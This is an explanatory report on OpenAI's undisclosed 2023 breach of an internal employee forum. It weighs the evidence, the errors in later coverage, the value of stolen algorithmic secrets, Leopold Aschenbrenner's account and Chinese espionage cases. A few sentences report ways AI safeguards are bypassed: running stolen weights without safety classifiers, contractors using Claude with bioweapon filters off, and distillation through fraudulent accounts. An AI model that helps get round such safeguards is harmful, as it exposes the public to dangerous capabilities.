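# OpenAI's undisclosed 2023 breach and the debate over what AI developers must disclose

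## What happened at OpenAI in 2023, and how did it come out?

In early 2023 a hacker gained access to an internal discussion forum at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and stole details about the design of its artificial intelligence (AI) systems. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board of directors, but not the public, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) or any other law enforcement agency. The theft became public on 4 July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported it, citing two anonymous sources. OpenAI then confirmed parts of the report in short statements to reporters, but it has apparently never published its own account.

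OpenAI is a frontier developer, one of the few companies, along with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. The hacker stole knowledge from the company. Companies usually announce a breach because customer data was taken, but no report suggests that happened here. The case has since contributed to a debate over what AI developers must disclose to outsiders when someone steals their knowledge.

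### What the intruder reached

A company like OpenAI keeps several kinds of valuable information in different places, and accounts of the breach often run them together.

The Times described OpenAI's discussion forum as a part of the company's internal messaging systems where employees talked about its latest technologies. No account names the software. Posts in such a forum can contain algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models. A thief can take these secrets by reading the posts, without copying any model.

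Source code is the text of programs, including those that prepare data, run the training and deliver the finished model to users. Programmers keep it in repositories, which also record each change. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves, and whoever has them can run the model. Customer data consists of the account details, conversations and files that users and business clients provide.

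According to every published account, the intruder reached only the forum, though the evidence that other material was untouched varies by item. The Times's two sources said that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, and that no customer or partner information was stolen. OpenAI later ruled out any effect on its source code repositories. Neither the Times article nor OpenAI's quoted replies mention model weights by name, but it is reasonable to infer that the weights were safe, since they would be stored in the systems that house the company's AI.

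An intruder in the forum could have read some code without opening a repository, because programmers often paste fragments of it into messages. Research notes can end up in messages too. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, OpenAI has in the past kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the messaging service Slack. Some employees worried that a determined outsider could find crucial information there. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and one of the report's sources also said the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

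A security breach is an event in which a person gains unauthorised access to a company's systems or information. A flaw that nobody has yet used is not a breach. Two days before the Times report, the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac application stored conversations as unencrypted text. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, covered the two stories together, but only the forum case was a breach, because the Mac problem was a weakness that a hacker could have exploited.

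Notification means telling particular recipients about a breach, such as a regulator, the police or the people affected, often in confidence, while public disclosure means telling everyone, for example in a published statement. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach but did not notify any law enforcement agency or disclose it publicly.

### The sequence of events

Five people told Reuters in 2026 that some OpenAI employees had warned top executives and the board, even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, that controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to obtain sensitive information with relative ease. The five spoke with the benefit of hindsight, but if they are right, OpenAI's leaders had heard the warning before the forum breach.

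The fullest reprint of the Times report, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), dates the intrusion to early 2023 but gives no month. Executives told employees about it in April 2023 at an all-hands meeting in the San Francisco offices. They also informed the board, but the article does not say when.

The executives decided not to announce the breach publicly because, the two sources said, the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since they thought the intruder was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government. OpenAI did not inform the FBI.

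The news made some employees fear that a state such as China could do the same. Sometime after the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, sent the board a memo about the danger of foreign theft. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, citing a leak of other information. On 4 June 2024 he appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and, according to the Times, alluded to the breach. The Times published the first details a month later, about fifteen months after the staff meeting.

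It is not quite certain that the podcast and the Times article concern the same event, although the Times treated them as if they did. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, summarised Aschenbrenner's story as a memo on security, followed by "a major security incident", after which Aschenbrenner shared the memo with the board. OpenAI told the Times that it had dealt with the forum breach and briefed the board on it before Aschenbrenner joined the company. If Aschenbrenner wrote the memo as an employee and the major incident came later, that incident can hardly have been the forum breach of early 2023. Either one of the accounts is imprecise about the order of events, or OpenAI had a second incident that nobody has described.

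### How good the evidence is

Nearly all of this account comes from one newspaper article that relied on two unnamed people. The Times described them as familiar with the incident and granted them anonymity because they were discussing sensitive company information. It cited them as sources for the theft from the forum, the limits of the hacker's access, the staff meeting, the board briefing and the reasoning about customer data. It gave no source for the executives' view of the hacker or the decision not to call the FBI, though both likely came from the same people.

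The article does not say how its two sources knew how far the hacker got. They may have seen the results of an internal investigation, or they may have heard what executives chose to tell the staff in April 2023, in which case they were repeating OpenAI's own account. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) called the breach relatively insignificant, but noted that this judgement assumes it was no worse than the company had told its employees. Nobody outside OpenAI has published anything that would test that assumption.

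The many news reports that followed added little. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), a Reuters story, repeated the Times account and noted that OpenAI had not immediately responded. OpenAI's on-the-record statements provide the new evidence.

OpenAI first acknowledged the incident on the record in the Times article. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company disagreed with former employee Aschenbrenner's descriptions of its security, "notably this incident, which we addressed and shared with our board". Her statement is missing from The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, a shorter reprint that also omits the board briefing. The Star probably used an earlier version of the article, from before OpenAI had acknowledged the breach on the record.

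Within days, OpenAI gave reporters a little more information. A spokesperson told Jackson (2024) by email that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees in 2023 (*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* printed a nearly identical statement, with "security issue" in place of "issue". The fix implies a specific fault, but the company did not say what it was.

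Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024) obtained the most detail from OpenAI. It paraphrases the company as saying that the hacker was a private individual without government affiliation and that the breach had affected no source code repositories. The first claim is firmer than the version in the Times, which reported that executives *believed* the hacker was a private individual with no *known* ties to a government. Business Insider may have dropped a hedge, or OpenAI may have become more confident; the company has published no evidence for either version. The article contains mistakes elsewhere, which is a reason not to rely on its exact wording.

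| Claim | The Times, July 2024 | OpenAI on the record |
|---|---|---|
| A breach occurred and OpenAI fixed its cause | Breach reported; OpenAI quoted as having "addressed" it | Confirmed to Jackson, Fox Business and Business Insider |
| OpenAI told its board and staff in 2023 | Two anonymous sources | Confirmed to Jackson and Fox Business |
| The staff meeting took place in April | Two anonymous sources | No quoted statement |
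| The hacker took design details from the forum | Two anonymous sources | No quoted statement |
| The hacker did not reach the systems that house and build the AI | Two anonymous sources | Partly confirmed: no source code repositories affected, per Business Insider |
| The hacker stole no customer or partner information | Two anonymous sources, as the executives' reason for silence | Attributed to the company by SecurityWeek for customer data, without a quotation |
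| The hacker was a private individual | Reported as the executives' belief | Stated as fact in Business Insider's paraphrase |
| OpenAI did not tell law enforcement | Reported without attribution | No quoted statement |

### Errors in later accounts

OpenAI told its employees about the breach in April 2023, as Morris correctly says. The Times put the intrusion in early 2023 but did not report when executives found out, so they could have taken days or months to tell staff. The most common mistake in accounts of the breach concerns the date. Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023* says executives learned of the breach in April, which can lead readers to assume the intrusion also happened that month.

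A second mistake is to take headlines about stolen "secrets" to mean that the hacker stole OpenAI's code, or even ChatGPT itself. The published evidence points to conversations about technology. The Star correctly reported in a caption that the breach exposed internal discussions and not the code behind the company's systems.

Retellings also disagree about who knew of the breach. Business Insider wrote that OpenAI never mentioned it to anyone, although the company had told its whole staff. Fox Business wrote that the board heard the news at the all-hands meeting, but the Times reported only that executives informed the board. There are other discrepancies too. Business Insider described Aschenbrenner as a former board member, while the Times gave his job as technical program manager. Several outlets refer to "hackers", though the Times and OpenAI both spoke of one person.

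A subtler error is that Jackson and Fox Business say OpenAI did not call law enforcement because it believed the hacker was a private individual. That may well be right, but the Times did not report it. According to the Times, OpenAI did not tell the public because no customer or partner data was involved, and it saw no threat to national security because it believed the hacker was a private individual. The Times reported separately that OpenAI had not informed the FBI.

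The 2023 breach is also easy to confuse with a later event that began in a different OpenAI forum. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at the security start-up Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's public community forum to the company's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless code change and stopped. In 2023, the intruder got into a forum for employees only and took information from it.

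### What has not come out

OpenAI's statements and the press coverage of July 2024 leave the basic technical facts of the breach open:

- The intruder's identity, and the evidence that this person acted alone and for no government.
- The way in. A stolen password, a software flaw and help from an insider would each fit the phrase "underlying issue".
- The date of the first access and how long it lasted.
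- How OpenAI detected the intrusion, and how much time passed before the April meeting.
- Which posts the hacker took, how many, and whether anyone else has since obtained them.
- Whether OpenAI told anyone outside the company in confidence, for instance its large investor Microsoft. The Times ruled out only law enforcement.

A criminal case might have made some of this public, but OpenAI did not report the 2023 breach to the police. In a separate case in October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Reporters could then draw on court papers. According to AsiaOne, these included a still from surveillance video and an account of what the engineer had allegedly looked up on an internal AI tool.

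## What could a thief gain from an AI company's internal discussions?

Someone who copies a discussion of methods may learn how to train better models of their own, even though they haven't obtained a model to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this technique before its publication could have made every language model they trained afterwards more useful.

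### What research discussions contain

Nobody has published the posts from OpenAI's forum, but research discussions at an AI company typically cover training results, failed ideas, design choices and plans. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that this material builds up in chat logs, email attachments and shared documents, which are often less well protected than the main copy.

Training runs show how a model's performance changes with its size, the amount of training data and the computing power (compute) used. A valuable result from them can be short. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to use most of it for larger models and less for extra data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule named Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025),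 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that this correction made training about 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023, although they are unsure which rule many developers had followed. DeepMind published the rule, but if it had kept it on an internal forum, a thief could have learned it from a single post.

Failed experiments also have value, and companies rarely publish them. A rival that learns that nine of ten ideas failed can spend its money on the tenth. A thief could also learn design choices, such as the structure of the network, how the training data is cleaned and the settings that keep a long run stable. Plans, such as the size and timing of the next model, help a competitor decide what to work on and when to release it, though they do not make training more efficient.

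Messages may also contain passwords or access keys, which could let an intruder go further into a company's systems.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has three unpublished methods. A data filter makes training 1.5 times as efficient, a new network design makes it 2 times as efficient, and a better training schedule makes it 1.3 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, a rival that copies all three gets about 3.9 times as much from the same computing budget. With $10 million of compute, it could train a model that would otherwise cost $39 million.

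The gain shrinks if the rival already has one of the methods or cannot put another into practice:

| The rival's situation (all numbers invented) | Calculation | Gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Copies all three methods | 1.5 × 2 × 1.3 | 3.9 times |
| Already uses the network design | 1.5 × 1.3 | 1.95 times |
| Already uses the network design and cannot get the data filter to work | 1.3 | 1.3 times |

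Even the figure in the first row is probably too high, because real improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested several training improvements separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual combined gain was only 7.9-fold. With the same degree of overlap on a logarithmic scale, the hypothetical 3.9 would fall to about 2.5.

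The gain also depends on how much compute the thief has. In the same experiments, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise an AI system's capability only as far as the available training compute allows. In that case, a thief with only a few computers would gain almost nothing directly, however good the stolen method was.

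### Are secrets worth as much as weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known study of theft from AI companies, concentrates on weights for two reasons. First, weights combine everything that went into a model, including the data, the methods and the compute, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4. Second, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

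RAND also focused on weights because they are easier to protect. Weights are very large files, so a company can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers. The architecture is much smaller, more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. RAND therefore left architecture and source code out of the study, though it called protecting them crucial. Its focus on weights is thus weak evidence that methods are worth less.

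Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who had warned the board about foreign theft, wrote in June 2024 that algorithmic secrets were "arguably even more important right now" than weights. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he reasoned that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would do little for China, and that stealing weights would really matter only in a few years, when models were far more powerful. Researchers were already developing the methods for those later models, so he thought companies had to protect the methods years before the weights.

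Aschenbrenner assumed that better methods multiply the efficiency of training by about 3.2 each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth as much as having 10 times the compute, and a four-year lead 100 times. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He pointed out that the United States was accepting large costs to restrict chip exports, which he thought raised China's computing costs only about threefold. He also expected developers to run short of training text soon and need new kinds of training, which a rival might not find on its own.

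The claim that a method can outlast any one model is strong. The argument's numbers are less certain because they assume a lead of several years. Its urgency comes from Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI able to do most intellectual work was only a few years away. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the assumptions behind that forecast needed more scrutiny.

In July 2026, RAND extended its framework to cover the theft of methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They drew on a 2025 workshop and interviews with security and AI experts to identify 44 ways of stealing these insights. Six are new to the framework, including coaxing information out of employees in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The researchers agree with Aschenbrenner that some insights are in certain respects more valuable than any single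 model, because a rival can apply them to several generations of models. They do not estimate the loss from the theft of a particular insight.

Their main remedy is to divide information so that nobody can see all of it. At the lowest of their five security levels, a thief with one stolen account may be able to read every research repository. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the third, the company creates formal compartments with separate access lists and monitors what passes between them. Such rules would break up a forum where employees from many teams discuss the latest technology, even though it is convenient for research. The top two levels, meant to stop capable states, would require isolated buildings and limits on staff travel.

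### Why stolen methods may be worth less

Outsiders often learn a company's methods without stealing them. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published both the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which together account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, sometimes without realising that their former employer regards it as secret.

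Rivals can find the same method independently. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain unique for years. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite reportedly using about a tenth of the compute, partly because of its own innovations. The low training cost DeepSeek reported covered only the final run. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that Chinese AI researchers are "genuinely innovative" and warned against assuming that their advances rest on theft alone. She added that American companies remain vulnerable to intruders and insiders who could steal algorithmic secrets.

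Know-how is hard to copy from text. A complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and some of the skill needed to operate it is known only to the people who built it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found that, among models from the same company, those near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom, after allowing for release date and compute. Some of that spread comes from models built for special purposes, but it suggests that a company does not always get the full benefit of its own methods. An outsider working from chat messages would probably do worse.

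In the same study, which covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to training compute. Company-specific advantages mattered more among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. But besides secrets, those advantages include good datasets and engineering skill, which a thief could not take from a forum.

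Methods still have value at the frontier. Compute for the top models grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which makes any other factor look small, but a rival that cannot buy more chips would still benefit greatly from a fourfold gain in efficiency. The arguments about publication and independent discovery apply less to failed experiments and plans, which a rival could not read in a paper.

### How developers judge the theft of a model

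In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told *The New York Times* that it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else had her company's latest technology. She said it might help a bad actor later, but called this "really speculative", according to The Star's reprint. Her view fitted the evidence at the time from studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which had found that AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's work on model weights, was more concerned about future models. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he said that AI models could plausibly have significant national security importance within two years.

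Developers now treat their strongest models as dangerous in the wrong hands. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit serious software flaws (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). Anthropic considered the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

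OpenAI's models reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs safeguards during development even if the company does not plan to release it.

Some of a public model's protection comes from classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without those filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for example, have identical weights, but Fable 5 has more classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document.

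Published assessments still cover weights more than methods. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on the security of model weights. After contractors misused access to Anthropic's models in 2026, the company said that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The statement about core networks may also cover algorithmic secrets, but they are not listed separately.

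### What this implies about the 2023 theft

If the published accounts are right, the hacker took information about how to build a powerful AI system but did not take a working model. Amodei's remark about Anthropic's technology is therefore a poor guide to the harm, because she was asked about possessing such a system.

OpenAI reportedly played down the breach because no customer data was taken and it believed the hacker was a private individual. Neither reason shows how much the stolen methods were worth. A private individual probably lacked the compute to use them, but could have sold or given them to someone who had it.

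The date of the breach suggests that the forum held both secret and public knowledge. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness, in June 2024, that AI companies had published nearly everything until about two years earlier. In early 2023, OpenAI's researchers were probably discussing some of the first important methods the company meant to keep secret, alongside many that rivals could read about elsewhere.

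Any advantage a thief gained has probably mostly disappeared. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given test score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. That is more than the 3.9-fold gain in the invented example, and it was available to the average developer without theft. Any serious commercial harm from the breach would most likely have come in the first year or two, when the public did not know about it.

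When the hacker copied the discussions, they could have been worth almost nothing, if they were chat about published papers, or as much as a severalfold saving to a well-equipped rival. Later progress by Chinese companies cannot narrow that range, because their own research and other sources could explain it. Examining the copied posts could narrow it, and OpenAI may know which ones they are.

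## Why did some staff fear Chinese espionage?

Some employees worried about China because, as GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* explained, if a private individual could break into OpenAI's systems, so could a foreign adversary. OpenAI's executives believed the 2023 intruder was a private individual, and no public evidence links the intruder to China.

The inference is reasonable, because a state has more money and more skilled hackers than one person and can recruit or pressure employees. But the intruder apparently reached only the discussion forum, so the breach did not show that a state could have taken the model weights or that any state had tried.

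*The New York Times* supported the fear with an example from Microsoft. According to The Star's reprint, the company's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress in June 2024 about Chinese hackers who had used Microsoft's systems to attack federal government networks. If Microsoft could not keep such hackers out, a much smaller company like OpenAI could hardly count on doing so.

### Aschenbrenner's account

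The best-known warning came from Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He gave his account in the June 2024 interview with Patel.

In 2023, Aschenbrenner said, he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, what he described as a major security incident prompted him to share the memo with a couple of board members. Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy that he had shared it. The board had apparently pressed them about security.

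The HR department then gave Aschenbrenner an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said the HR representative told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He admitted that he had probably not been very diplomatic.

In spring 2024 a company lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that soon turned adversarial. The lawyer asked how much security advanced AI would need, whether the government should be involved, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The lawyer also asked about his conduct in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Aschenbrenner had been one of the few employees who did not sign a letter against the board. OpenAI searched his digital files, found what it called a leak, and fired him.

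Aschenbrenner said the company told him explicitly that the security memo was a major reason for his firing. He said he was told that the leak led to dismissal instead of another warning because he had already been warned about the memo.

### The alleged leak and OpenAI's denial

The Information first reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Its only source was a person with knowledge of the situation, and it could not establish what the two had leaked.

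Aschenbrenner said his leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he called normal practice at the company. He had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still linked to internal slides, but outsiders could not open the link.

When Aschenbrenner asked which part of the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything the human brain can do, by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because OpenAI had publicly given its superalignment project a four-year horizon. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming during the investigation, because he did not initially remember who had received the document, and objected to some of his policy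 conversations with outsiders.

OpenAI did not respond that June to Transformer's request for comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation".

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Goldman (2025) wrote in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that Aschenbrenner considered the memo the real reason for his dismissal. In the interview, Aschenbrenner said only that the memo had made the penalty for the alleged leak more severe. OpenAI could believe that the leak was the cause and still have taken the earlier warning into account, but in that case Bourgeois's denial was misleading.

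Much of the story rests on Aschenbrenner's word alone:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| He raised concerns about security inside OpenAI | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| He sent a memo to board members | His account; the Times also reported a memo to the board |
| A major security incident followed the memo by a few weeks | His word alone |
| HR warned him for going to the board | His word alone |
| HR called fear of Chinese espionage racist | His word alone |
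| OpenAI fired him, citing a leak | His account, The Information and Goldman |
| The leaked document contained nothing sensitive | His word alone; OpenAI disagreed, by his own account |
| The memo contributed to his dismissal | His word; OpenAI denies that his concerns led to it |

Aschenbrenner stood to benefit from an account that made him look prescient. Goldman notes that, at the time of the interview, he published *Situational Awareness* and launched an investment fund on the same theme. He also said he had turned down nearly a million dollars in equity because OpenAI wanted him to sign a non-disclosure agreement in return. That suggests he cared about being free to speak, but it doesn't make the details of his account more accurate.

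Some former colleagues doubted his discretion. Two people told Goldman they had heard him tell the head of another AI company, at a party, how many AI chips OpenAI had. He and the company head denied this through representatives, and Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with his dismissal.

### Was his "major security incident" the forum breach?

The Times assumed that Aschenbrenner's incident was the forum breach. The date when he joined OpenAI makes this unlikely.

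Aschenbrenner probably joined OpenAI after it told staff about the breach in April 2023. He joined the superalignment team when it was new, and OpenAI announced that team in July 2023. He also said that when he left, he was just short of his equity cliff, the time an employee must work before receiving any shares. At start-ups this is usually a year. If OpenAI used the same period, Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in April 2024, would have started after April 2023.

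These dates fit OpenAI's statement that it had dealt with the breach "before he joined the company", quoted in CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*.

Patel's transcript once linked the words "major security incident" to a source. A footnote now says the linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but doesn't identify either one.

OpenAI therefore probably had a second incident, though Aschenbrenner may have used the word "incident" for a discovery about the earlier breach. Bourgeois disputed his "characterizations" of the forum breach in particular, which makes a second incident less certain. She may have accepted the reporters' assumption that the forum breach was the incident he had described, or he may have said more about that breach elsewhere.

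If there were two incidents, the forum breach did not prompt Aschenbrenner's memo. He would have written it because of what he saw of OpenAI's security after the company said it had fixed the problem. The memo would then be more worrying as evidence about OpenAI's defences, but less useful as evidence about the breach. The employees who feared China in April 2023 would be a separate group, whom the Times did not name.

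### Warnings from other employees

Other employees besides Aschenbrenner also complained. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five sources who said that employees had warned OpenAI's leaders since before ChatGPT's launch, and that some of them came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

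One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. According to AsiaOne, the monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much material. An intruder with one employee's account could therefore learn more today than in 2023.

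The sources had a similar worry about the research notes OpenAI kept on GitHub and Slack. In both cases, the company had made information easy for staff to find, which helps researchers build on each other's work but also helps intruders.

Another complaint involved internal tools for testing AI systems. Three sources told Reuters that researchers' changes to these tools did not always go through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). The company says it now reviews them periodically.

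OpenAI disputed that it had neglected security. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann said that the company was among the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI added that the monorepo held neither all of its code nor the model weights. Matt Knight, its head of security, had told the Times in 2024 that OpenAI began investing in security years before ChatGPT. Both Knight and the employees could be right, because a company can spend a lot on keeping outsiders away while letting its own staff see too much.

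In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, one source told Reuters. In November, OpenAI announced a new round of internal security tests with an outside company, Cathedral Systems. Reassigning that many engineers suggests that the leadership now sees serious weaknesses, though AI agents that can search code for flaws have also increased the threat since 2023.

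Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blamed the problem on competition between companies. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest national adversaries. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that when two employees raised an alarm about the security of model testing, executives told them the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

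The Reuters sources did not say that China had obtained any of this information. As Radar Digital points out, their testimony does not show that the weaknesses led to any leak.

### Evidence of Chinese theft from AI developers

Cases at other companies show that the general fear was well founded. In the clearest case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in January 2026 of seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft.

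According to the US Justice Department, Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, starting in May 2022. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run AI models. To avoid detection, he pasted text from them into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Meanwhile, he took steps to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Google did not become suspicious until December 2023.

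To convict someone of economic espionage, a US jury must find that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Prosecutors in Ding's case did not have to prove that Chinese officials had ordered the theft. His lawyers argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets. The jury rejected that argument, but the same kind of wide internal access worried staff at OpenAI.

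The Google thefts took place at about the same time as the OpenAI breach, but OpenAI's employees could not have known about them because prosecutors did not announce the case until March 2024. The thefts show that a thief may want technical documents even without a model.

In October 2024 OpenAI reported an attempted intrusion by SweetSpecter, a group it suspected of being based in China. It said the group had posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and sent OpenAI employees emails with an attachment containing malicious software, which would have given the attackers control of the victim's computer. OpenAI said its security systems blocked the emails before they reached corporate inboxes. The security company Proofpoint had described a closely related campaign in May 2024, aimed at fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation.

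Developers have also accused Chinese companies of copying models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In a memo to a congressional committee the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

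Distillation is weaker support for the fears of 2023. Collecting a model's answers does not require access to the company's internal systems, and it does not reveal the model's weights or the company's research notes. The accusations of distillation also come from competitors of the accused companies. They do show strong demand in China for what American developers know, although companies anywhere might want the same thing.

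| Case | What the thief took or wanted | Strength of the evidence | Link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Documents on AI chips, networks and software | Jury conviction | Intent or knowledge that China's government would benefit |
| OpenAI, reported 2024 | Control of employees' computers | OpenAI's report; Proofpoint described a related campaign | Suspected base in China; no public proof of state direction |
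| Anthropic, reported 2026 | Answers from Claude | The company's own report | The accused are Chinese companies |

None of these cases shows Chinese government hackers reading a developer's internal discussions. The Google case comes closest to what OpenAI's employees feared, but the thief was an employee with legitimate access, so it better illustrates the risk from insiders than from hackers. It also raises the difficult question of whom AI companies should hire.

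### The hiring question

Federal and California law forbid OpenAI to keep people out because of their nationality, as The Star's reprint explains, so the company cannot respond to fears of Chinese espionage by refusing to employ Chinese citizens. The main federal statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on national origin, and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act contains a similar ban. There are some exceptions. For example, the government can require a security clearance for certain jobs, and an employer may need an export licence before it shows controlled technology to a foreign citizen. Neither rule lets a company exclude a whole nationality from ordinary research.

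Policy researchers told the Times that barring foreign talent could also significantly slow AI progress in the United States. By some measures, China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that used leading AI papers to track where top researchers had studied, found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of those at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. A developer that rejected these researchers would lose many of its best candidates, and some would probably go to work for Chinese rivals.

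Knight told the Times that OpenAI needed the best and brightest people working on the technology. "It comes with some risks," he said, "and we need to figure those out." He did not say how the company would do that.

Even without a formal ban, suspicion can fall on people because of where they or their parents were born. The Justice Department's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that began in 2018, is a cautionary example. In one case, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over his alleged ties to China, then dropped the charges a year later. When the department ended the programme in February 2022, it said that prejudice had not driven its decisions, but that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

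This history may explain why an HR department would react badly to a memo about Chinese spies, if Aschenbrenner's account is right. If he warned only that the Chinese government might try to steal from OpenAI, HR was wrong to call the memo racist, because the warning concerned a state and its intelligence services. The criticism could have been fair if he had suggested that Chinese colleagues were untrustworthy, but nothing in the published accounts shows that he did.

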